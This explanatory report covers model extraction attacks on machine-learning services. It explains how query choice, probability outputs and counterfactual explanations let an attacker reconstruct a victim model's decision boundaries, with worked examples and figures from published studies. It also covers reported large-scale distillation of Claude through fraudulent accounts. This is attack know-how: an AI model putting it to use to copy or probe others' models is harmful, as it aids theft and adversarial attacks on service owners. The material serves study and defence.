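# How query selection in model extraction attacks determines what a victim model's decision boundaries reveal

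## Model extraction and how its success is measured

A model extraction attack is an attempt to copy a machine-learning model by querying it. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or training data, but can send inputs through the owner's interface, record the outputs, and use these input-output pairs to build a second model that behaves like the original.

Suppose that a bank runs a classifier which predicts whether a loan applicant will repay or default, and that brokers can consult it online. A broker types in the applicant's income and existing debts and gets one word back. Someone who wants the bank's model without paying for it could invent two thousand applicants, submit them all, and fit a model to the two thousand answers. The bank's classifier is then the victim model and the copy is the surrogate. (Usage varies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of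 Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write "target model" and "substitute model" for the same two things.)

With only two numbers per applicant, a graph can show the bank's whole victim model, with income on one axis and debts on the other. A line separates the region where the model predicts "repay" from the region where it predicts "default". This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Anyone who knows where it runs and which class is on each side can reproduce every prediction the model makes. Larger classifiers also have decision boundaries, but nobody can draw them. For example, an image classifier that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so its boundaries are surfaces in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

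Some queries narrow down the position of the line more than others. Almost any sensible rule would predict "repay" for an applicant with a vast income and no debts, so that answer eliminates hardly any candidate lines, while the answer for an applicant close to the line eliminates many. The query policy is the rule the attacker uses to choose the next inputs, and the query budget is the number of answers the attacker may obtain, including repeats.

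A model can answer a query with a hard label, such as "repay", or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, such as 0.83 for "repay" and 0.17 for "default". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists several grades of access: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. An attacker should generally do better with more of this information.

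In-distribution inputs resemble the data the victim was trained on and is meant to handle, which here means ordinary loan applications. Out-of-distribution inputs come from any other source, such as forms with a random number in every box. The terms are loose. For a classifier of animal photographs, pictures of furniture and pure static are both out-of-distribution, though they are probably not equally useful as queries.

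### Origins and motives

Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how an attacker could recover a two-class linear classifier, one whose boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, from hard labels alone. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues gave the problem its present form in 2016 with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which studied commercial services that let customers train a model and, in some cases, charge other people for its predictions. They trained victim models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then copied them through the prediction interface. Copying a decision tree (a chain of nested questions about the input) trained on German credit records took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. BigML's minimum charge at the time was between 10 cents and 5 dollars per thousand queries, depending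 on the subscription, so an attacker copying someone else's tree would have paid between about 12 cents and 6 dollars. Several of their attacks solved equations for the victim's parameters, which requires the service to return probabilities.

The obvious motive for extracting a model is to save money, and Jagielski and colleagues call an attacker with this motive a theft adversary. Whether extraction does save money depends on the case. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) calculated the costs for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs that would cost at most about $2,400 to label commercially. One published attack needs 20 million queries, all of them invented. It costs less than the owner's labelling only if each answer costs less than $0.00012, and Google's minimum price in 2016 was about four times that. An attacker who already holds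 3,000 in-distribution photographs breaks even at 80 cents per answer, but human workers would label those photographs for $120, at the 4 cents per label used in the same calculation. CIFAR-10 is a favourable example for anyone sceptical of the savings, because the pictures are free to collect and the calculation leaves out the cost of training. Extraction looks more worthwhile for the classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, which its owner had trained on a billion proprietary images.

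Other attackers want the copy as a tool. A spammer can study a surrogate of the spam filter to find messages that slip past it, then try those on the real filter. An attacker interested in the training data can run attacks on the surrogate that need full access to a model's parameters. Some models also expose training data directly when copied. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of kernel logistic regression, which stores training examples in the model, so extracting it recovers significant information about individual examples. Jagielski and colleagues group these uses under reconnaissance. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also treat extraction as a step toward recovering training data and constructing inputs that mislead the victim.

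A model that writes text has no single boundary separating one class of prompts from another. It chooses one fragment of a word after another, and two quite different replies to the same prompt may both be good. People still copy such models by training a weaker model on a stronger one's replies, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills, above all coding and the use of software tools, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The counts and the attribution come from Anthropic, which is also the injured party. The NSA, CISA and FBI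 later made the same accusation against six companies, including these three, in a joint advisory whose title begins *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

### Describing an attacker

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by the in-distribution data it holds, the other data it can draw on, and the query policy it uses to pick inputs from both. In the bank's case, these might be a few hundred genuine applications from a broker's files, an unlimited supply of randomly completed forms, and a rule that the next form submitted is the one for which the current surrogate's prediction is least certain.

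The description is useful because published attacks tend to differ in all three respects at once. Suppose two teams attack the bank's classifier. One starts from 5,000 genuine applications, uses the "least sure" rule, and gets a surrogate that is right for 90% of applicants. The other submits random forms in random order and gets 70%. The first team may well credit its rule, but the 20-point difference could come from the rule, the genuine applications, or the two in combination, since a rule can only choose from the queries available. Separating these effects requires also running the "least sure" rule on random forms and submitting genuine applications in random order, with the same budget and the same kind of answer throughout. Shafran and colleagues ran controlled experiments like this and concluded that the in-distribution data mattered more than the query selection policy.

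### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

"90% right" is only one way to score a copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish several goals that earlier work often conflated. V(x) is the label the victim gives to an input x, and S(x) is the surrogate's label.

Accuracy is the probability that S(x) = y, where x is an input from the task and y is its true label, regardless of what the victim predicts. Fidelity, or agreement, is the probability that S(x) = V(x), where x comes from some stated distribution. Fidelity ignores the true labels, so a faithful surrogate repeats the victim's mistakes. Since every real victim makes some mistakes, the two goals conflict. An attacker who wants a good loan model, for example, would prefer a surrogate that corrects the victim's errors.

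Functional equivalence is much stricter. It requires the surrogate to return the same output as the victim on every possible input. Such a surrogate has a fidelity of 1 on every distribution and the same decision boundaries as the victim, but its parameters can differ. For example, the ReLU unit, common in neural networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias feeding a ReLU unit and halving the weights leaving it doesn't change the network's output, so no set of queries could tell the two versions apart.

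An attacker also cannot always reach functional equivalence in practice. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks whose output differs from zero only in a tiny pocket of the input space. If each input number can take p values, a network with a single hidden layer of 3k units can have a pocket as small as one part in p^k of that space. In the worst case, an attacker needs on the order of p^k queries to find it. With 256 values per pixel and k = 4, the network has only twelve hidden units, but the attacker may need over four billion queries. These networks were designed to be difficult, and an ordinary trained network may have no such pocket. Still, they show that a query informs the attacker only about the region where it lands, unless the attacker can assume something about the rest.

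An invented example shows how far accuracy and fidelity can diverge. Ten people apply to the bank:

| Applicants | What happens | Victim predicts | Surrogate A predicts | Surrogate B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | repay | repay | repay | repay |
| 7 and 8 | repay | default | default | repay |
| 9 and 10 | default | default | default | repay |
| Accuracy | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
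| Agreement with victim | | | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two surrogates are equally accurate. Surrogate A matches the victim on every applicant, including the ones the victim gets wrong. Surrogate B predicts "repay" for everybody, so it has no decision boundary, and the attacker has learned nothing about where the victim's boundary lies.

The 6 out of 10 is the lowest agreement possible here. Two models that are each right on 80% of the inputs must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 60% of them. In general, if both have accuracy a, their agreement is at least 2a − 1. If a victim and a surrogate are both 95% accurate, their accuracy alone guarantees 90% agreement, so a paper that reports 91% shows almost nothing about whether the surrogate copied the victim's errors.

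The same table shows why a fidelity figure should be reported with the distribution of inputs used to measure it. Surrogate B would score 100% fidelity if tested only on people like applicants 1 to 6, and 0% if tested only on people like applicants 7 to 10.

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this problem by reporting two error rates. Test error is how often the copy and victim disagree on held-out data similar to the training data. Uniform error is how often they disagree on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and 10,000 samples were enough to estimate it in their experiments. (They call one minus either error "extraction accuracy", which this report calls fidelity.) Test error is enough for an attacker who wants to use the copy on real applicants, but it may badly mislead one who wants to know the boundary everywhere.

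Jagielski and colleagues measured how large the difference can be on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave the attacker the victim's own training images and training procedure, so the two models differed only in their random choices, which were the starting parameters and the order in which each model saw the images. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 60.2% of images made of uniformly random pixels. Fixing all the random choices that the researchers controlled raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because the graphics hardware still introduced variation.

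Their models were about 90% accurate, so they had to agree on at least around 80% of the test images. The 60.2% is harder to judge because random pixels have no true class, so accuracy sets no such minimum. If the victim put most static into one class, a surrogate that always answered with that class would also score well. The experiment does show that two networks can learn the same images from the same labels and still place their boundaries quite differently in regions where no training image lies. It covers only one dataset and one way of training, so the 93% should not be read as a general ceiling.

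### Transferability

An attacker who wants to fool the victim cares about another region. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker can use the surrogate to search for such alterations without querying the victim. Transferability is the rate at which adversarial examples made on the surrogate also fool the victim.

Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity makes more adversarial examples transfer, but transfer depends on fidelity on altered inputs. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, agreement on adversarial examples was 67.1%, much closer to the figure for random pixels than to the one for ordinary images. An adversarial example is an ordinary input pushed just across the surrogate's boundary, and it fools the victim only if the victim's boundary lies within the same short distance in the same direction. Two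 models can agree on nearly every unaltered image even when their boundaries are not this close. A large enough push may cross both boundaries even where they lie far apart, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the alteration.

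## How labels alone locate a decision boundary

### What one label rules out

Before the first query, the victim's boundary could be any boundary that a model of its type can have. Each hard label rules out the boundaries that would have produced a different label. Suppose the bank's model uses only a credit score from 0 to 1 and predicts "repay" above a threshold that the attacker doesn't know. If the model answers "default" for a score of 0.4, the threshold must be at least 0.4.

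If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a query at 0.5 removes half of the possible positions, whichever label it returns. A query at 0.99 will almost certainly return "repay", which removes only the top 1%.

The information in a label is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label from a victim with k classes carries at most log2(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, about 3.3 for ten and about 10 for a thousand. It carries the maximum only if the attacker considered every class equally likely. If the attacker was already 99% sure of a two-class answer, the label carries 0.08 bits on average, and if the attacker was certain, it carries none.

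Ten labels from a two-class victim can form only 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 candidates under any query policy.

### Bisection

Finding the bank's threshold to within 0.001 means picking one of a thousand intervals, which takes at least ten labels. Bisection needs only ten. The attacker first queries 0.5. If the label is "default", the threshold lies in the upper half, and the next query is 0.75. If it is "repay", the next query is 0.25. Each label halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide.

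An attacker who has to choose all the queries in advance needs about a thousand evenly spaced ones to narrow the threshold to an interval 0.001 wide. Most of these add no information, because if a score of 0.3 is labelled "default", every lower score must be too. Random queries do worse because they leave uneven gaps, and the threshold is more likely to fall in a wide one. The attacker needs about 2,000 of them to reach the same interval width on average. Each extra decimal place of precision requires three or four more queries with bisection, but ten times as many with an evenly spaced grid.

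Bisection depends on the label changing only once between the two ends. If the bank also rejected the very highest scores as probable fraud, scores of 0 and 1 would both return "default", and the attacker would not have the two differently labeled scores needed to start. If the label changed three times, bisection would find one of the changes without revealing that the other two exist.

### From a threshold to a line

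The same method works on a classifier with two inputs. Suppose the victim computes a hidden score, x1 + 2·x2 − 2, and returns "positive" if the score is zero or more and "negative" otherwise. The attacker knows that the boundary is a straight line but doesn't know the numbers. Three queries, at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3), return "negative", "positive" and "positive". The boundary therefore crosses the segment from (0,0) to (3,0) and also the segment from (0,0) to (0,3), and the attacker can bisect each one. The first search goes like this:

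| Query | Label | The crossing has x1 between |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | negative | 1.5 and 3 |
| (2.25, 0) | positive | 1.5 and 2.25 |
| (1.875, 0) | negative | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| (2.0625, 0) | positive | 1.875 and 2.0625 |
| six more queries | | 1.998 and 2.001 |

Ten queries on the other segment put its crossing between 0.999 and 1.002. In total, 23 queries, three for the endpoints and twenty for the bisection, locate both crossings to within about 0.003. A line that crosses the axes at 2 and 1 has the equation x1/2 + x2 = 1, or x1 + 2·x2 = 2, which is the victim's boundary. The scale of the hidden score remains unknown, but it doesn't affect any label.

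If the attacker draws a line through the midpoints of the two final intervals, it is off by about 0.0005 at each axis. The error grows farther from the axes. At x1 = −100, the true boundary is at x2 = 51, but the attacker's line passes through 51.04.

An attacker who knows that the boundary is straight can also work out which queries to skip. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly which labels an attacker can infer from any given set of answers. Each label gives a linear inequality on the unknown weights and threshold, so the remaining candidates form a region with flat sides (a polyhedron). To test a new input, the attacker computes the highest and lowest score that any remaining candidate gives it. If both have the same sign, the label is already settled. In the example, the three endpoint answers alone settle the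 label of every point where x1 and x2 are both positive and add up to 3 or more, so a query at (5,5) would waste money. They also settle the label of every point where neither coordinate is above zero.

### Linear classifiers with many inputs

A linear classifier with d inputs has a flat boundary of d − 1 dimensions, which is determined by any d points on it in general position. Finding the boundary therefore takes roughly d bisections, plus the work of finding pairs of inputs with different labels to bisect between. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a procedure for this that needs one positive input, one negative input and the ability to query any input.

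The attack starts from the positive input and changes its features one at a time to match the negative one. The label must flip along the way, so the feature that changed last before the flip has a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries. Bisection along that feature then finds an input just on the negative side of the boundary. Because the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary, the attacker can set this feature's weight to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the flip. Moving the input one unit further into the negative side along this feature then puts it at a known distance, in score, from the boundary.

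From there the attacker finds the weight of every other feature by changing that feature until the label flips. In the two-input example, the attacker might set the weight of x1 to 1 and step back from (2,0) to (1,0), where the score is −1. Raising x2 to 0.5 flips the label. That half unit raised the score by 1, so x2 must have a weight of 2.

Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, for any chosen ε, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee requires a lower bound on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. Without one, the attacker could not tell a zero weight from one so small that the label flips only a million units away.

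Bisection also needs features that vary continuously. Many spam filters record only whether each word is present, which leaves no midpoint to test. For such a filter, Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still found an efficient way to get a spam message through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. This was closer to their aim, since a spammer doesn't need the whole boundary.

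Tramèr and colleagues tried Lowd and Meek's procedure on two-class logistic regression models, which have flat boundaries. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. They compared it with adaptive retraining, in which the attacker repeatedly fits a surrogate to the answers so far and then queries the inputs where the surrogate's predictions are least certain. With 827 queries on average, adaptive retraining produced surrogates that matched the victim on over 99% of tested inputs. It did better than Lowd and Meek's procedure on some small query budgets, but clearly worse once the budget covered a search along every feature. This is expected, because measuring features one by one gives no information about the features not yet reached.

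### Extraction as active learning

Choosing which examples to label is an old problem in machine learning. A passive learner receives labelled examples drawn at random, while an active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually because a person must be paid for each label. Query synthesis, the most permissive form of active learning, lets the learner make up any input and request its label. Human labellers may find an invented image meaningless, but a deployed model will label any input in the right format.

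Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that a query-synthesis learner can serve as an extraction attack. If an algorithm can learn any model of a given type to within error ε, with probability 1 − δ, from q labels, then an attacker can run it with the victim supplying the labels and have the same chance of success with the same number of queries. This lets an attacker use every positive result in the active-learning literature. The argument assumes that the attacker knows the type of model and that the victim answers truthfully, though the paper also bounds the extra queries needed when some answers are wrong.

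In those results, a passive learner needs on the order of d/ε labels to copy a linear classifier, while an active learner needs on the order of d·log(1/ε). Here d is the number of input features and ε is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original may disagree. With 64 features and constant factors ignored, 1% disagreement requires 6,400 labels passively and about 425 actively. At 0.1%, the figures are 64,000 and about 640.

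*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) gives exact conditions for this gap. The boundary must pass through the origin, the labels must contain no errors, and the inputs must come from a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve or the uniform distribution over any convex region. The paper proves that passive learning then takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, and that no passive method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Its active method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε))·log(1/ε) labels.

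In each round of the active method, the learner queries only inputs in a narrow band around its current guess at the boundary. Two flat boundaries that meet at a small angle assign different labels only in the thin wedges between them. Under a log-concave distribution, most of the probability in those wedges lies close to the boundary, because inputs far from the distribution's center are rare. The learner can therefore predict nearly every label outside the band. As the guess improves, the angle shrinks and so does the band.

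Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested how well query synthesis works in practice. They used an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang that approximately tracks the remaining candidates and constructs inputs to narrow them down quickly. They attacked a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The attack took 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each, to bring the surrogate's weight vector within 10⁻⁴ of the victim's, with both scaled to length 1. No method that sees only two-class labels could guarantee that precision with fewer than about 840 queries, because roughly 2^840 directions in 64 dimensions are distinguishable at that precision.

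The researchers decided when to stop each attack by comparing the surrogate with the victim's true weights, which a real attacker couldn't do. Ending the attack once the surrogate stopped changing gave comparable results. On a breast cancer dataset, the same attack took 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's procedure took more than 900 and left a distance of 0.162. The comparison is a little unfair to Lowd and Meek, who did not set out to minimise that distance.

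Fidelity depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the distance between the weight vectors. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a distance of 10⁻⁴ means that the two models disagree on about 3 inputs in 100,000. If the real inputs cluster near the boundary, disagreement could be much more common.

Even for linear classifiers, choosing queries can fail to reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives bounds on that number that depend on the particular boundary as well as on the input distribution and the desired accuracy. Suppose the boundary need not pass through the origin and cuts off a corner containing one input in a thousand. An attacker choosing among typical inputs would have to query about a thousand of them before seeing a second label, and could not begin bisection until then. This is why, as Balcan,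 Hanneke and Wortman note, lower bounds of order 1/ε are common for such boundaries, which would leave active learning no better than passive.

They warn against taking those bounds at face value, however, and prove that active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially. The two positions are compatible because the corner has a fixed size for any particular victim, so the attacker has to find it only once and can then refine the boundary with few queries. An attacker with a small query budget may still run out before finding the corner.

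### Boundaries with many pieces

The 23 queries in the two-input example located the whole boundary because the attacker knew it was a straight line. Suppose a different victim uses the same score but also returns "negative" everywhere inside a circle of radius 0.5 around the point (2,2). All 23 queries lay on the axes, so this victim would have given the same answers, and the attacker's copy would be wrong throughout the circle.

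The boundary of a deep network can bend in a great many places, and in networks built from ReLU units it consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Bisection can still locate single points on it. Any two inputs with different labels have at least one crossing between them, and about ten queries will narrow one down to a thousandth of the distance between the inputs. But that crossing reveals little about the boundary elsewhere. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who knows nothing else about a flat piece would need 150,528 crossings on it to work out its tilt, or about 1.5 million queries at ten per crossing. The attacker would then have to repeat the process for the next piece.

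The problem arises even in much simpler models, such as decision trees. A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes, so its boundary has many faces. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm whose label count grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The algorithm requires that no path through the tree test the same feature twice and that the data lie on a regular grid. The paper shows that without these assumptions the label count becomes polynomial.

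Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted trees from labels alone without such assumptions, but needed 244,188 queries for a tree trained on census records. Tramèr and colleagues' method, which also uses an identifier for the branch each input ends up in, needed 18,323. The labels-only copy was right on 80.2% of test inputs and the victim on 81.2%. Those accuracies alone guarantee only that the two agree on at least 61% of test inputs.

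Choosing queries near the boundary can still help when the boundary is curved but fairly smooth. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked support vector machines with curved boundaries. At each step they generated random inputs, queried the one closest to the surrogate's current boundary and retrained the surrogate. On four datasets this took between 5 and over 200 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining. When they reran adaptive retraining, it used many of its queries on line searches. But on three of the four datasets their copies were about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, so some of the reduction in queries came from accepting a worse copy.

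Tramèr and colleagues found that the advantage over random queries shrank as the boundaries became more complicated. For linear models with more than two classes, searching along lines for boundary points was no better than querying at random, possibly because the searches were spread over several boundaries. Adaptive retraining still did better. For small neural networks, with about 1,100 parameters on average, neither method gave much benefit over random queries at the budgets they tried. The copies agreed with the victims on 99.16% of test inputs, but this took about 108,200 queries per model.

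The link with active learning gives no query count for a deep network, because it only carries over the guarantees that learning theory already has. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that working out how one query affects the set of remaining candidates is very complicated for such models. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, nevertheless read their work as proof that extraction is inevitable within some number of queries. That may be true, but it matters little unless an attacker can make that many queries. Sanyal and colleagues limited their own attack to 8 million queries, plus a small number for set-up, to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier from hard labels, whereas an earlier method needed 4 billion.

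Some published attacks on neural networks report using far fewer queries, including one that copied a BERT text classifier with around two thousand. Shafran and colleagues find this suspicious because extraction and active learning are so similar. An attacker who could choose queries that well would also have an exceptionally good active-learning method, but active-learning researchers report smaller savings in these settings. In line with their own controlled experiments, Shafran and colleagues attribute the difference to data the attackers already had.

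## What probabilities and counterfactual explanations add to a label

Finding the line x1 + 2·x2 = 2 from labels took 23 queries, 20 of which narrowed down the boundary's location step by step. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. A probability can also show how far away the boundary is, and a counterfactual explanation gives a point on or near it. These answers reduce the attacker's need to search near the boundary and make some queries valuable that would be useless with labels alone.

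### Solving for the parameters

Suppose the victim in that example is a logistic regression model. It computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input and b is a constant called the bias, and converts the score into a probability of "positive":

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the answer. The right side is linear in the unknown weights and bias. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and with d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. The example needs three:

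| Query | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w1 + b = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | w2 + b = 0 |

The solution is b = −2, w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, which gives both the exact boundary and the scale of the score. An attacker could not recover the scale from labels alone, however many they collected.

The queries work as long as no equation is redundant. For example, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) all lie on one line and reveal nothing about w2. Random inputs almost never line up like this, so Tramèr and colleagues query at random. The point (5,5) has log-odds of 13 and gives as good an equation as any other point, even though the attacker could already infer its label.

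This depends on how many digits the victim returns. If it rounds to two decimals, the three answers in the table become 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, and the attacker calculates weights of about 0.998 and 1.992, which are still close to the true ones. But the probability at (5,5) is 0.9999977, which rounds to 1.00, and the log-odds of 1.00 are infinite. So when the victim rounds, the attacker again has a reason to query near the boundary.

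In 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regression models on Amazon's service. The one trained on handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the one trained on census records took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. They also extended equation solving to logistic regression with more than two classes and to small neural networks. Attacking these two kinds of model with labels alone took up to 100 times as many queries.

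Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree's confidence value depends on the training examples that ended up in the same leaf (the end of a branch), so it is the same for every input in that leaf and doesn't measure the distance to a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify the leaf instead. If two leaves both predict "repay", with confidence values of 0.91 and 0.84, a change from one value to the other shows that the input has crossed a split, even though the label is the same.

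Some services also accept inputs with blank fields. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) explain that a blank feature can make the tree stop at a split on that feature, which reveals the threshold. They report that earlier attacks on trees often did poorly or failed without such rich outputs. Their own attack reads the tree's branching from the hardware it runs on, so they had an interest in finding the older methods weak. Still, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 queries to copy a tree from labels, which is consistent with that report.

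### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have changed the bank's decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that gets a different label, such as the same application with a salary $500 higher.

An exact counterfactual is the closest input to the original that the model labels differently. It must lie on the decision boundary or just across it, because otherwise it could be moved slightly toward the original without changing its label, and it would not have been the closest. One explanation therefore gives an attacker a point at the boundary that would take a series of bisection queries to find from labels alone.

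The nearest counterfactual also shows that every input closer to the query has the same label as the query. These inputs form a ball around the query that the boundary cannot pass through, and the ball is larger when the query is farther from the boundary. A query far from the boundary usually reveals little when the attacker sees only its label, but with a counterfactual it can rule out a large region as a location for the boundary.

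With counterfactuals, the attacker also doesn't need a long search to find a rare class. If the decision boundary cuts off a small corner of the input space, an exact counterfactual for any input outside that corner lies on the boundary.

How much one explanation reveals about a linear classifier depends on how the service measures "closest". With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual reveals the whole boundary. In the two-input example, the counterfactual for (0,0) is (0.4, 0.8). A circle growing around (0,0) first touches the boundary at that point. A circle has only one tangent at each point, so the boundary must be the line through (0.4, 0.8) at right angles to the radius. The direction from (0,0) to (0.4, 0.8) shows that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the point then fixes the bias.

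The argument works for any number of inputs and any differentiable norm, meaning a distance whose "ball" has no corners or edges. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 labels on a 64-input classifier. One exact Euclidean counterfactual would have given its boundary, and one label would have shown which class was on each side.

A service might instead measure distance by adding up the changes to each feature. This is called Manhattan distance, and it favours explanations that change few features. It is a polyhedral distance, meaning that its ball has flat sides and corners, and in two dimensions the ball is a diamond. A diamond growing around (0,0) first touches the boundary at its corner (0,1), and many lines pass through that corner without cutting into the diamond. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and that x2 has at least as much weight as x1, but not exactly how the boundary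 tilts.

To find the tilt, the attacker collects d independent points on the boundary. Every counterfactual in this example changes only x2, so different starting points can lead to the same boundary point. For example, (0,0) and (0,−5) both lead to (0,1). Otto and colleagues' procedure uses one query to find the direction of change and then picks d starting points that lead to different boundary points. It therefore needs d + 1 counterfactuals, or 65 for a classifier with 64 inputs.

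An applicant who follows an exact counterfactual but falls a dollar short will be rejected again. Robust counterfactuals avoid this by staying a set margin beyond the boundary. To extract a model from them, Otto and colleagues' procedure also needs the label of every starting point, because the label determines whether the equation adds or subtracts the margin. Under a polyhedral distance, this doubles the total to d + 1 robust counterfactuals and d + 1 labels. Under a differentiable distance, the attacker needs one of each, which is no more than a working copy requires with ordinary counterfactuals.

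The doubling probably gives little protection. These counts are upper bounds, so another procedure might need fewer queries. Otto and colleagues show that if the service uses the same distance to choose the explanation and to set the margin, moving from the explanation back toward the starting point by the margin lands exactly on the boundary. A bank would also normally state its decision along with the explanation, so an attacker would get the extra labels without extra queries.

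All these results assume exact counterfactuals and continuous features that can take any value, which is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Otto and colleagues note that real services often use approximate methods to find counterfactuals. If the service returned (0.5, 0.8) instead of (0.4, 0.8), the attacker would infer weights in the ratio 1 to 1.6 instead of 1 to 2.

### Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

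When the boundary is curved, attackers usually train a surrogate on the victim's answers. In 2020, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs proposed training it on both the original queries and their counterfactuals. Wang, Qian and Miao found in *DualCF* (2022) that this can pull the surrogate's boundary away from the victim's, a problem they call decision boundary shift.

Suppose the bank approves applicants with credit scores above 0.70. The attacker queries 0.10, which gets "default", and receives 0.71 as a counterfactual with the label "repay". A surrogate trained to separate these two examples confidently will tend to put its threshold about halfway between them, near 0.40. The training data doesn't show that 0.71 is right next to the boundary and 0.10 is far away. The size of the error also depends on where the query falls, so the surrogate changes a lot from one run to the next.

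The attacker can fix this by requesting a counterfactual for the counterfactual. Submitting 0.71 might return 0.69, labelled "default". A surrogate trained on 0.69 and 0.71, without the original query, puts its threshold near 0.70.

If the victim is linear, Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair gives the boundary exactly. They assume the service moves an input straight toward the boundary and overshoots it by the same amount in both directions, but the attacker does not need to know that amount. In the two-input example, the pair might be (0.5, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.6). Their midpoint, (0.4, 0.8), is on the boundary, and their difference, (0.2, 0.4), has the same 1 to 2 ratio as the weights.

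Wang and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks trained on two artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices. They averaged the results over 100 runs. With few queries, training on pairs gave the highest agreement on all five datasets, and the results generally varied less between runs. The advantage shrank with more queries, because training on many ordinary answers also produces a good surrogate. The method uses two explanation requests for each starting point, so a fair comparison should give the other methods twice as many starting points.

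Other tests support their account of the problem. The method did worse when they shuffled the data in a way that could split pairs across training batches. Adding the original queries back to the pairs improved the surrogates slightly, which suggests that distant queries do harm mainly when no close examples on the same side balance them. On the real datasets, Euclidean counterfactuals worked better than Manhattan ones when queries were few. This fits Otto and colleagues' result, although that result covers only linear models.

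### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, for example by voting. Their boundaries consist of flat faces, each at a fixed value of one feature. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) give an algorithm that uses exact counterfactuals to recover such boundaries perfectly.

The algorithm starts with a box containing every possible input and requests the counterfactual closest to its center. In the paper's example, the box is a unit square, and the counterfactual for (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature differs, so the algorithm cuts the square at x2 = 0.4. It then treats each part as a new box and finds another cut at x1 = 0.7 in the upper part. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, so the algorithm stops splitting it.

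A counterfactual search that finds no change of label within a box of continuous inputs can show that the model gives the whole box one label. No finite set of labels could establish this unless the attacker already knew something about the boundary. However, the service must let the attacker confine the search to a chosen box, and the attacker must be able to trust it when it finds nothing.

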